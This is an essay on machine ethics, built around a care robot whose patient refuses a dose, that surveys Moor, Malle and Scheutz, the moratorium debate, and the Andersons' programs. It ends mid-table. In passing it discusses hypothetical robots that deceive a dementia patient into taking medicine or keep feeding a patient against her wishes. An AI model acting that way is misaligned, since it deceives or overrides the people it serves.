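# Should Robots Reason About Ethics, and How Should They Voice Moral Judgements?

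## What it means for a robot to judge and to say so

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how people can build machines that act on moral considerations. Many of its examples come from care work. A care robot helps an ill or elderly person, at home or on a ward, with daily tasks that often include taking medicine. Suppose the robot reminds a patient to take a pill, and the patient says no. The robot can accept the refusal, urge the patient again or tell a nurse.

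How a robot should respond when a patient refuses a dose depends on facts that a reminder schedule does not contain. Missing a vitamin tablet does almost no harm, while missing a heart drug may put the patient in hospital. The patient may have thought the matter over, or may be confused after a bad night. A robot that always gives way will sometimes let a person come to harm, but paging the nurse at every refusal treats an adult as a child.

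### Safety, verdict and statement

When people call a robot "ethical", some mean that it does no harm, some that it works out what is right, and some only that it talks about right and wrong. The care robot could do any one of these without the others.

A machine can be safe without making moral judgements. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle describes a hot iron that switches itself off as the simplest form of machine morality. A pill dispenser that locks after one dose is similar, because engineers considered the harm beforehand and built in the safeguard. Designers could handle a patient's refusal of medication the same way, with a fixed rule that pages the nurse after a second "no". The rule would catch most of the dangerous missed doses, but it would also page the nurse when a patient refused vitamins.

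A verdict is a machine's internal result that an act is required, allowed or forbidden, before the machine tells anyone. One way to reach a verdict is explicit ethical reasoning, in which the machine represents moral considerations, such as the harm of a missed dose and the patient's right to decide, and derives a result from them.

A stated judgement is what the patient hears, for instance "You really should take this one." A robot can reach a verdict without stating it. It may conclude that the refusal is acceptable, log it and keep quiet. Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), allow for this case: a machine may be able to judge and decide without being able to communicate about morality. A robot can also state a judgement without reaching a verdict about the patient in front of it. Designers who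 have a view about skipped doses can record the sentence "It would be wrong to skip this dose" and have it play whenever the microphone picks up a refusal. This is a scripted judgement, a moral statement that people write in advance and a recognised situation triggers.

A robot could also both make moral judgements and voice them, yet say something that conflicts with its own judgement. This would happen if one program classifies a patient's refusal as acceptable while another, which controls speech, keeps urging the patient to comply. To the patient, all these robots may sound alike.

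### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The idea of building moral limits into machines came from fiction. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) describes how Isaac Asimov, aged 20 and tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, began in 1940 to write about robots with three laws in their brains, in order of priority: do not injure humans, obey them, and protect yourself. The same article gave machine ethics its name, but research followed slowly. Colin Allen, a philosopher of mind, recalled in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he had started with a technical question, whether a computer could compute the ethics of Kant or of Bentham. By the time *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) appeared, the field had held a symposium, where researchers presented a learning program based on duties, a mechanised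 logic of obligation, a neural network for ethical decisions and a tool for analysing cases. The paper distinguishes machine ethics, which concerns what machines themselves do, from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with computers. Work continues in dissertations such as *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), which is about giving machines capacities for moral reasoning and action.

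The field's most used classification comes from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sorts machines by the role ethics plays in what they do.

| Kind | What puts a machine in it | Moor's example | The care robot in that role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | Robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders | Any care robot, since its reminders can help a patient or wear one down |
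| Implicit ethical agent | Its design has ethical considerations built in, usually about safety | Cockpit devices that warn pilots of the ground or of another plane | A robot whose dispenser locks after one dose |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies and processes ethical information and works out what to do, even when principles conflict | Asimov's fictional robots, which consult their laws before acting | A robot that weighs the missed dose against the patient's right to refuse |
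| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) | Normal adult humans | A robot that understands the refusal and freely chooses its answer; none is known to exist |

One machine can belong to several kinds at once. The boundary between implicit and explicit is also blurred. A dispenser with one rule about double doses is clearly implicit, but if a robot has forty rules, some overriding others, it is hard to say which added rule would make it explicit.

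Moor distinguishes explicit ethical agents, which act *from* ethics, from implicit ones, which act only *according to* it. Two care robots may both accept a patient's refusal, one because its reminder timer ran out and the other because it found that the patient's choice outweighed a small harm, and an observer at the bedside would see no difference. Because people often disagree about the right answer, Moor suggests judging an explicit agent's competence by asking it for justifications and checking whether they match those of good human decision-makers. This test was reasonable in 2009, but it is weaker now that a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can give a robot a persuasive justification that played no part in its decision.

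Anything short of a full ethical agent may not "judge" at all. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that machine ethics is one consistent notion, because weak versions credit machines with "having an ethics" on grounds people would not normally think sufficient, while strong versions may describe machines that do not exist. Moor answers this sort of worry with the example of a chess computer, which plays well without awareness because it receives the right information and processes it well. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a complex system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals, without assuming that it really has them. In that sense a care robot can judge a refusal acceptable. Moor thinks research can proceed without settling whether the robot also cares about the patient.

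### Who settles the answer

In *Moral Machines*, Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach draw a different distinction, between operational and functional morality. A machine has operational morality when its designers have settled the answers in advance, and functional morality when it assesses the situation itself and responds to what it finds. The nurse-paging rule is operational. A robot that checks which drug is involved and how late the dose is before deciding whether to page anyone has at least begun to be functional.

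Wallach places all technology on a continuum with two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is what a device can do, and ethical sensitivity is which inputs it can use in deciding. Yale Scientific gives the examples of a hammer, which has neither, and a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. The care robot gains autonomy when engineers connect it to the nurse's pager, and sensitivity when it can register that the patient seems confused. When a device has enough of both, nobody can list every combination of inputs and actions in advance. Allen and colleagues add that engineers often cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation, partly because separate teams build the parts and no one person understands the whole.

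In *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), Scheutz and Malle describe a case in which a fixed rule fails. An imaginary robot looks after a largely immobile patient and must get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. The patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The drug would be harmless, but the robot can't reach its supervisor because the wireless link is down. It is obliged to keep pain low and not to give medicine without permission, and it cannot do both. Scheutz and Malle use "moral dilemma" for a conflict in which an agent ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both.

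The software Scheutz and Malle describe has both operational and functional parts. Before each step of a script, a component called the Action Manager checks whether the step is on a list of forbidden acts written by people. If it is, the program searches for a permitted alternative. If there is none, the program consults a moral reasoner, if the robot has one, on whether to override the ban because not acting would be morally worse. Without a recommendation to override, the robot does not carry out the script. Scheutz and Malle present this as a first step from implicit to explicit agents, and they report no trial of it with patients.

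Writers draw the line between operational and functional morality in different places. Müller describes operational morality as ethics that someone programs in and functional morality as ethics that the system develops. A robot that uses hand-written logic to assess each refusal would therefore be functional for Wallach and Allen but operational for him. The terms are still in use. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, speaks of "functionally moral systems" when discussing limited artificial moral agents, which are machines built to make moral decisions and act on them but without full human capacities.

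### Five elements of moral competence

Malle and Scheutz use moral competence, the set of abilities people need to take part in moral life, as a design target for robots. They list what ordinary people expect of one another and ask how much of it people will expect of a robot, without making any claim about what "true" morality is. The list has five elements, and a robot may have some without the rest.

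A norm is a rule that a community expects its members to follow in a given setting. Which norms apply and which take priority depend on the situation, and people's norms change as they learn. For the care robot, urging a patient to take a pill may be fine in private but wrong in front of visitors. Respect for the patient's wishes may matter more than punctuality when a vitamin is due, but less than safety when insulin is due. Malle and Scheutz thought in 2015 that building a system of such norms was feasible for a limited setting such as elderly home care. A robot's speech alone is weak evidence that it has such a system, because it can recite the ward's rules and still apply the wrong one. Malle and Scheutz expect the most convincing evidence to come from the robot's decisions or the violations it notices.

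**Moral vocabulary.** The robot needs words for norms and people's qualities, for violations and those who commit them, and for responses such as blaming, excusing or forgiving. At the bedside it must not say "you refused" to someone who forgot, or "you must" when it means "you may". A robot can demonstrate this element fully through speech. Malle and Scheutz proposed starting from a structured set of keywords, but a language model can now produce moral words in any quantity, which makes this the easiest of the five elements to provide. Fluent moral talk is therefore poor evidence that a robot has the other four.

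**Moral cognition and affect.** The robot has to notice that something has violated a norm and then judge the person involved, which takes information about causes, intentions and what the person could have done instead. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a store without paying. About 75 percent of people judge that she did it intentionally. The act looks like an accident if she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room, and like theft with a reason if she was homeless and needed it. The care robot has the same problem when it finds the pill still on the tray at nine, because the patient may have refused it, forgotten it or slept through the reminder. Anyone can test some of this ability by telling a robot Sharon's story and asking for its judgement, but a good answer does not show that the robot would interpret the tray correctly. Malle and Scheutz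 find no compelling evidence that judgement requires feeling. They think the difficulty is in how the robot delivers its judgement, because a coldly stated assessment of a serious wrong could upset a listener who expects some concern or outrage.

**Moral decision and action.** Detecting violations is easier than acting well, and young children learn to do it first. Malle and Scheutz look for signs of reasoned choice: the agent represents its goals and options, searches for relevant information, weighs values and probabilities, and chooses a course of action it can still revise. The care robot must choose among accepting the patient's choice, pressing the patient to reconsider, and telling the nurse, and it must change course if the patient mentions having taken the pill at seven. A robot can't show this ability through speech alone, because it may speak well about respecting a patient's choice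 and then page the nurse every time. Malle and Scheutz argue that if a robot's actions clearly show that it cares, those actions will count for more than the internal structure that produced them.

Moral communication requires the robot to voice its judgements and explain its own conduct. It should justify pressing the patient if it did so on purpose, but give the cause if a clock fault set off the reminder at three in the morning. Speech is the natural medium for this, except when the robot should withhold criticism. Malle and Scheutz expect people to regard robots as low in status, and those of low status are not always free to criticise, so a robot should sometimes stay silent unless safety requires it to speak.

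Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and open to blame, if they perceive in it a system of norms and at least one of the other elements. This is a conjecture, and their paper reports no experiment testing it. If it is right, a robot that talks well may easily be treated as a moral agent, because people could take a few apt remarks about what is expected on the ward as evidence of both norms and a moral vocabulary. Perceived moral agency, the degree to which people think a robot can tell right from wrong and act on it, could then be high even if the robot has never judged anything.

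## The arguments for and against giving robots ethical reasoning

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) collected the reasons machine ethicists had published for building robots that make moral judgements, rejected all of them, and called for a moratorium on selling robots with supposed ethical reasoning skills. Their criticism applies only to robots that reason morally about a situation without a person's input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety. It covers a care robot that weighs a missed dose against the patient's right to refuse, but not one that pages the nurse after the patient says no a second time.

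Machine ethicists replied at length. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects signed replies from eight researchers and commentators, who often disagree with one another. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* considers the reasons one at a time and defends a limited version of the project.

### Will robots have to make moral choices?

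Those who think artificial moral agents are inevitable point to the spread of robots. Sales of professional service robots rose by 25 percent in 2015, to 41,060 units, more than a quarter of them for defence, and robots were also entering hospitals and elder care. Scheutz argued that any ordinary situation can become a moral one, because what a robot does or fails to do may hurt somebody. An autonomous robot will respond in some way, so its designers should equip it to respond well.

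Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this argument would also apply to phones, fridges and kettles. These can harm people too, especially if a leak of personal data counts as harm, but nobody thinks a kettle needs to reason about ethics. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home works among vulnerable people, and its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to reason about right and wrong. Their other example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and looks for signs of a heart attack in the caller's breathing and speech. Lives depend on it, but the human operator decides what to do.

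The philosopher Fabio Fossa, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, answers that Corti has no moral role because it does only part of the operators' job. If a health service automated the whole emergency line, the system would take over whatever moral judgements the operators had made. Designers could make the system stop and wait for a person whenever a moral question came up, but it would then no longer be autonomous, and few customers would want it.

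On Fossa's account, robots need ethics only if people decide to automate a morally demanding task completely. Adam Poulsen, who works on the design of care robots, expects the worldwide shortage of caregivers to make this necessary. The roboticist Alan Winfield agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. He points out that in 2019 the only ones in existence were a handful of laboratory prototypes, which made a halt to their sale look premature. Formosa and Ryan add that if something is inevitable, that is no reason to favour it, only a reason not to bother opposing it. Fossa's claim is hard to fault, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to automate the conversation about a refused dose.

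### Is safety enough?

Scheutz also claimed that morally competent robots are the only way to minimise harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines through safety features and limits on use. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. Machine ethicists, they say, are the first to propose adding moral reasoning. The critics argue that machine ethicists who want something beyond safety should explain what it is, because calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

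Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case in which a merely safe robot falls short. First, it would not pull anyone out of a river, though it would avoid pushing anyone in. Second, it has no way to choose between people, as a robotic triage nurse must when there is too little medicine for everyone waiting. Third, it ignores values that compete with safety, so it would try to make sure a patient always takes their medicine, even when the patient refuses it. They add that robots need ethical reasoning in such cases only where passing the judgement to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or for some other reason unnecessary or inappropriate.

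Fossa imagines a patient a hundred years from now whose body is failing but whose judgement is sound. A robot feeds and hydrates her without ever hurting her. When she decides to stop eating and let herself die, the robot keeps feeding her. The feeding is safe, but many people would think it wrong.

These cases show that a care robot's behaviour has to respect more than safety, but not that the robot must do the weighing. Alejandro Rosas, another philosopher writing in Poulsen and colleagues' paper, thinks the programmers of today's healthcare robots can do this weighing for them. A patient's needs are facts, and people who hold ethical principles can write rules of the form "if the facts are these, do this" without putting the principles into the machine. A rule to stop feeding when a competent patient says stop would have dealt with Fossa's case. Rosas sees a clear need for explicit reasoning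 only when a robot can learn about any kind of fact and move freely in the world, though he allows that a robot meant to make patients feel cared for might need some of it before then.

So the disagreement is about how many situations rules written in advance can cover, as is the argument from complexity, which Van Wynsberghe and Robbins treat as a separate argument. If designers cannot foresee every situation, as Allen and colleagues argued, then they cannot write a rule for each one, and the robot needs some moral competence to guide its actions. The critics would instead restrict the setting in which the robot operates. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this doesn't matter because the program can only play Go.

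Robbins later called a stronger version of this "envelopment". A dishwasher works inside a box, so its makers don't have to worry about it hitting someone, as the makers of a humanoid dishwashing robot would. Formosa and Ryan answer that self-driving cars would need very large boxes. Zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers would leave people everywhere else exposed to more dangerous human drivers, and one car could still break down in front of another inside the zone.

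A care robot is partly like the dishwasher, because a locked dispenser encloses the pills well. But nobody can enclose a conversation with a patient, who may say that she took the dose at seven, that the pill is the wrong colour or that she no longer wants to live. Winfield does not accept complexity as a special objection to ethical robots. He argues that the world is unpredictable, especially with people in it, so every robot in it is somewhat unpredictable too, with or without ethics.

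### Trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists hope that people will trust robots more if the robots have built-in moral limits. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone can trust a machine rather than just rely on it. People feel betrayed when someone they trust fails them, but only disappointed when their car breaks down. They also ask what the public is supposed to trust: the algorithm, which would have to be open to scrutiny; its designers, who would need a code of conduct; or the development process, which would need standards and certificates. Finally, they find it inconsistent to argue that complexity makes robots unpredictable and then ask people to trust them.

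Formosa and Ryan think that people can trust machines in two ways, by being able to predict what they will do and by understanding why they do it. Ethical reasoning may weaken the first kind of trust while making the second possible. A weapon with built-in moral limits might not explode if it detects a child, so it is harder to predict than an ordinary bomb. A care robot might also decide, for moral reasons, to deceive a patient with dementia so that she takes her medicine, and the deception would make it less trustworthy.

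Winfield points out in Poulsen and colleagues that nobody will know whether ethical reasoning raises trust until someone runs field trials. He guesses that it does not. An elderly person should be able to ask her robot "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?", and if the robot then behaves as it said it would, she may come to trust it, whether or not it can reason about ethics. In a study with 102 participants, Poulsen found a care robot that adapts to its user's values to be acceptable and usable. But people can accept a robot without trusting it, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins warn that people also accept things they shouldn't, such as phones that track where they go. Experiments could do more to settle the argument about trust than the other arguments for ethical reasoning, and the answer may well differ from robot to robot.

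One argument for giving robots ethical reasoning is that it might prevent misuse. In the 2012 film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again. A robot able to evaluate the request could refuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. A car with a built-in breathalyser will not start for a woman who has had a few drinks, even if she is fleeing a violent partner. If an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, the robot must either contribute to poor health or overrule an adult.

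Formosa and Ryan think the breathalyser example supports their own side. They argue that the fixed device strands the woman because it cannot take her danger into account, while a car that could consider it would at least have a chance of doing the right thing. Poulsen disagrees, arguing that a breathalyser exists to keep everyone safe and that one with discretion could face a dilemma in which either choice gets someone hurt.

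The philosopher Erica Neely says that whether the robot should fetch a fourth glass of wine depends on what the robot is for. If the person accepted it as a guardian of her health, she has already consented to some interference, and the robot may refuse. If it is there to fetch things, it should fetch the wine, just as a grabber for reaching high shelves doesn't limit what its user can take down. But Neely also points out that patients may refuse treatment or withdraw from it, and that in palliative care a fourth glass may do more good than harm. A care robot that could consider all this might be better than one that could not.

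Even so, Neely calls the prevention of misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building artificial moral agents, since people can drop heavy objects out of windows and nobody demands that all objects be light. Winfield adds that ethical robots carry their own risk, because he and a colleague found that an ethical robot is easily turned into a harmful one. The question of who decides what counts as misuse remains open. In the Andersons' reply, the doctor has a large say because she can instruct the robot to call her if the patient starts drinking heavily, but the patient may disagree with her about what counts as misuse.

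### Could machines reason better than people?

In 1994, the computer scientist James Gips suggested that a robot could live as a moral saint, which very few people do. It would not get tired, favour its relatives or lose its temper. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that calling a robot morally better requires a standard, and that philosophers disagree about what the moral truths are and whether any exist. Consistency is good only if the principles are right, because a robot with a bad principle will make the same mistake every time. They add that good moral judgement may need emotions, and that people who hand over their moral decisions to robots may lose the skill of making them.

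Rosas thinks this kind of scepticism is misplaced. He argues that few sceptics would dismiss human rights as a fiction, so there is already enough agreement to start from. He also thinks people who act badly usually know the norms but give in to selfishness or favouritism, which designers can leave out of a machine. Formosa and Ryan make a smaller claim that does not depend on moral truths. In a sudden emergency a human driver acts on instinct, but a self-driving car may have time to take moral considerations into account, which they think is better than ignoring them.

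Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, have built programs that handle dilemmas in medicine. Writing in Poulsen and colleagues, they propose that machines should act alone only in domains where there is a consensus on what is right. This largely solves the problem of the missing standard, but it limits how much better than people such a machine could be. It may be more reliable than an exhausted nurse, but it can hardly be much wiser than the ethicists whose consensus it depends on. Winfield says more bluntly that it is a fallacy that robots resolve dilemmas better than humans do, citing his own experiments with a robot in a dilemma.

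The replies to the worry about lost skills are mostly relaxed. Poulsen compares it to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and Neely says she doesn't leave all her arithmetic to a calculator. Formosa and Ryan take it more seriously for care work, where carers exercise important moral skills with vulnerable people. The worry is fair, but it applies to automation in general. A nurse who no longer deals with refusals gets less practice at talking to reluctant patients, whether the robot reasons about each refusal or follows a fixed rule.

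Gips also hoped that people would learn about ethics by trying to program it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation all shape human judgements, so people will learn little about them from a machine that runs on a theory. However, the Andersons gave a program called MedEthEx a set of human judgements about patients who reject a recommended treatment, and it produced a principle that they believe nobody had stated before. As Sharkey (2017) reports in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, the principle is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and would either do the patient some harm or deprive them of a great benefit.

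Formosa and Ryan grant that ethicists might have found this without a computer, but that does not mean they would have. This is a respectable reason for research, but it has little bearing on whether the robot at the bedside should reason about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept it without changing their conclusion, since their moratorium covers sales but not academic study.

### Can the care robot do without moral choices?

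Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want engineers to build safe robots, call them safe robots, and leave moral roles to people. Sharkey, a computer scientist, similarly would keep robots out of roles that she thinks require moral understanding, such as caring for older people, minding or teaching children, and even tending a bar, where someone has to decide who should not get another drink. She still thinks robots can offer people things they would not otherwise have.

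A medication round is easy to design along these lines. The robot reminds the patient, opens the dispenser and records whether the pill is gone. If the patient refuses, it records this and tells the nurse, who decides whether to talk to the patient, call the doctor or accept the refusal. The robot has the same standing as Corti. Its job requires no ethical reasoning, and the arrangement could work well on a ward with a nurse nearby.

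A care robot can be built to make no moral choices itself, but its role still requires someone to make them. In this case, the designers and the ward manager made choices about privacy and respect in advance. They decided that the nurse should know about every refusal, including those a patient would rather keep to herself. They also decided how often the robot repeats a reminder and whether it does so in front of visitors.

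Passing the judgement to a nurse takes the nurse's time, and in some places there is no nurse. If a patient at home refuses a dose at night and nobody answers the page, the robot will still do something, even if it only falls silent or keeps repeating the reminder. Formosa and Ryan's condition holds in this situation, because the robot cannot pass the judgement on. A designer could still write a default for it, such as calling an emergency line about insulin and letting everything else wait until morning. Neither the critics nor their opponents give figures for how often such a default would go wrong, or for whether a robot that weighed each case would do any better. A hospital choosing between the two designs would need those figures.

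In a paper with colleagues, Poulsen proposes a compromise: designers should build in safety first, then let the robot make ethical decisions within predetermined situations, but never against its safety features. He describes an autonomous wheelchair that stops when its sensors detect an obstacle. It may hand the controls to an impatient user who wants more independence, but it takes them back if she is about to hit something or someone.

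Putting safety first is sensible for a wheelchair, which can injure other people. It is much less sensible when a patient refuses a dose, because it could mean that the medication always takes priority over her refusal. As Neely points out, patients may refuse treatment. A competent adult's right to refuse is more than a preference that the robot can satisfy once her health is secure, so a designer who adopts Poulsen's ordering still has to define safety for cases where the only person at risk is the patient refusing.

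### Must a moral judge be a moral agent?

Other critics think a machine is the wrong kind of thing to be moral. Sharkey draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the biology of mammals. Mammals feel pain and look after themselves, and the chemistry of attachment extends this care to their young and their kin. Humans also enjoy approval and suffer when others shun them, which leads them to adopt social standards as their own. A robot has no living body and feels no pain. It does not care about itself, so it has no concern to extend to a patient.

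Sharkey admits she cannot prove that robots will stay this way, but she sees little evidence that they won't. She also thinks researchers use the word "ethical" too freely. The Andersons have programmed a small humanoid robot to decide whether to remind a patient again about her medicine and whether to report her for not taking it. Formosa and Ryan treat this system as an example of the artificial moral agents that care work needs. Sharkey thinks it would be more accurate to say it is about patient reminders.

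The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021) that engineers could at best build a shallow imitation of ethics. In his view, a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in that situation, and the force of a moral claim depends in part on the life of the person making it. A nurse who has sat with many dying patients can say "I think you should take this" with an authority that the same words lack when a robot says them.

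The Andersons answer the point about feelings by arguing that emotion often leads people to act badly. They think a robot should recognise the feelings of the people around it but doesn't need any of its own. Neely adds that Kant's ethics is supposed to apply to every rational being, whether or not it can feel. These replies answer Sharkey fairly well but Sparrow less well, because a robot could reason faultlessly and still have no life of its own to back up what it says.

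Another concern is who is responsible when a robot's ethical decision leads to harm. Suppose the care robot accepts a patient's refusal of a heart drug and she ends up in hospital. Formosa and Ryan find three worries in the literature. First, people may blame the robot when they should blame its developer or owner. There is some evidence for this, since people tend to treat robots as responsible even when they clearly are not. Second, there may be nobody who deserves the full blame. Third, blaming a robot may be pointless, because it is unclear how anyone could punish it.

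Sparrow applies the second worry to autonomous weapons. He argues that when a weapon breaks the laws of war, no human is responsible for the deaths if nobody programmed it to do so, could have foreseen that it would, or could control it once it had started. He concludes that using such weapons is immoral. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, whom Sharkey follows, argues that humans always remain responsible. People who lay a landmine are responsible for the deaths it causes, even if they are far away when it explodes. A more sophisticated mine that assessed the situation before exploding would still follow rules that people helped make.

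Formosa and Ryan treat this as a practical problem. A dog's owner is responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it, and the law could make manufacturers or owners responsible for robots in the same way, or make all users pay into an insurance scheme. They concede that some people will still want to see a culprit punished, which insurance cannot provide. The Andersons see an advantage in their machines not being full moral agents, since the blame then goes to the people who designed and built them. In the heart drug case, a hospital could name in advance the person responsible for the refusals its robot accepts. This would not remove every dispute about fault, but it would make it harder for everyone involved to blame the robot.

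Even if the critics are right that a robot cannot be a moral agent, it might still reach sound moral verdicts, just as Moor's chess computer plays well without awareness. To conclude that robots should not compute moral verdicts, the critics need the further premise that only a moral agent should produce the verdict that determines how a robot treats someone.

There are several defences of this premise, but none covers every case. Sharkey argues that robots will judge badly because care requires an understanding of people and social situations that they lack. That may be true of a general companion robot but not of a program that only handles cases where someone refuses vitamins. Sparrow's point about authority matters a great deal when a robot urges a dying patient to continue treatment, but hardly at all when it decides to repeat a reminder in ten minutes. The argument from responsibility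 supports the premise only where no person can reasonably answer for the result.

A fixed rule also satisfies the premise, because a person wrote it, even though that person never met the patient. Anyone who relies on the premise must therefore hold that a person's judgement about patients in general, made perhaps a year earlier, is better than a computed judgement about this patient tonight. Sometimes it will be, especially if the computation is poor, but that has to be shown for the case at hand. The premise does not rule out a robot that works out a verdict and gives it to a nurse as advice, because the nurse then makes the decision.

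### Which robot, where and for what

Formosa and Ryan conclude that we should ask what sort of artificial moral agent is appropriate, in what setting and for what purpose, rather than look for a blanket answer. The sort matters because a machine that handles moral questions in a single domain is far easier to build than one that can handle them anywhere. They thought simple single-domain machines were already possible and general ones were a distant prospect. The setting matters because a car about to crash cannot wait for a human decision, while a system that advises an emergency operator can. The purpose matters because Neely's two robots could be identical machines and still need to give different answers about the wine.

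The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept robots in hospitals and other morally charged places. Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster only needs to be safe, and they urge caution about leaving the care of vulnerable people to robots. The two pairs still disagree about whether any robot's ethical reasoning would be worth having.

A refused dose is easiest to handle on a staffed ward, where the robot can report the refusal and would gain little by reasoning about it. The case for reasoning is stronger at night in the home of a clear-headed patient, provided that the robot handles only a few drugs, has the doctor's instructions for each, and someone answers for its decisions. Dementia makes the problem harder still. Under the principle that MedEthEx produced, a carer should challenge a harmful refusal that is not fully autonomous, but someone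 must first judge whether the patient understands what she is refusing at that moment. Sharkey's doubts about robots are strongest on this question, which is a good reason to wake a person to make the judgement.

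## How a robot can work out a moral verdict

Before a robot can decide whether a patient's refusal of a dose justifies waking a nurse, someone has to put the moral question in a form a computer can calculate. A language model can produce a verdict from patterns in the text it learned from, but other designs use considerations that people can list and inspect. Michael and Susan Anderson score each action on a few duties. Alan Winfield's robots simulate the consequences of each action. A more recent design adds a unit for moral reasons to a robot that learns from rewards.

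### Learning which duty outweighs another

The Andersons started with the simplest way to compute ethics, which is to add up happiness. Jeremy Bentham held that the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY that calculates this. For each person an action affects, the user enters how pleasant the result would be, from −2 to 2, and how likely it is, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products.

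JEREMY's theory can justify violating one person's rights whenever other people gain enough, and Anderson and colleagues moved on from it for this kind of reason. As an illustration, suppose a care robot is deciding whether to keep urging a patient to take a vitamin. She will very likely hate it, which counts as −2 × 0.8, or −1.6. Three relatives will very likely be somewhat pleased, which adds 3 × 1 × 0.8, or 2.4. Urging her therefore scores 0.8. Leaving her alone pleases nobody in particular and scores 0, so JEREMY recommends urging her.

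The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 proposed seven duties, among them keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Each duty is binding unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular situation. Ross left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition, which lets them rationalise whatever they feel like doing. To prevent this, the Andersons collected cases where ethicists already agree on the answer and had a machine learning program find a rule that reproduces those answers.

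Their program MedEthEx compares a health worker's two options when a competent adult refuses treatment: trying again to persuade the patient, or accepting the decision. An ethicist scores each option on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. Scores for the first two duties range from −2 to +2. An option gets −2 on harm if it will probably lead to severe harm that the health worker could have prevented, and +2 if it will probably prevent such harm. Trying again scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the health worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous, and +1 if not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

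MedEthEx learned from four cases. In the first, a patient whose religion forbids medication refuses an antibiotic and will probably die. The doctor should accept his refusal because it is fully autonomous. In the second, a patient refuses a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus because he has heard a false rumour about it. His refusal is not fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept it. In the other two cases, the doctor should try again to persuade the patient. One patient is in denial about his cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, and the other, who seems depressed, refuses a simple operation that could transform his life.

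For each case, the program subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic trails by 4 on harm and by 4 on benefit but leads by 3 on autonomy. The program begins with a rule that counts every action as better than every other. It then raises the required minimum leads until no wrong answer satisfies the rule. If this also excludes a right answer, the program adds an alternative condition that covers it. The finished rule has four alternative conditions, and one of them is a lead of at least 3 on autonomy, however great the harm. Only fully autonomous refusals have such a lead, so MedEthEx always accepts them.

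Only 18 combinations of scores are possible in this dilemma, and the rule also gave the accepted answers for the 14 that the program had not seen. A person could fill in 18 answers by hand, so the learning is modest. The program is useful because it turns a set of answers into a principle that people can read and dispute.

### A refused dose in numbers

In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson apply the method to a medication reminder system that has to decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses a dose. Their new program starts with no duties and builds a list of them through an exchange with an ethicist.

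The ethicist first enters a case in which the patient will be harmed without the medicine, and the right answer is to notify. In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right answer is to accept the refusal. From this the program infers a duty to *minimise* benefit, which the ethicist rejects. Something must count in favour of not notifying, so the program prompts the ethicist to name it, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy. In the third case, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms disappear, and the right answer is to notify. On the existing scale, this case has the same scores as the one about comfort but the opposite answer, so the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by letting benefit run from −2 to +2 instead of from −1 to +1.

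The table gives the Andersons' scores for the three cases, with the duties in the order avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy.

| What the refused medicine does | Notify the nurse | Accept the refusal | Lead of notifying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the patient a little more comfortable | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +2, −2 | Accept |
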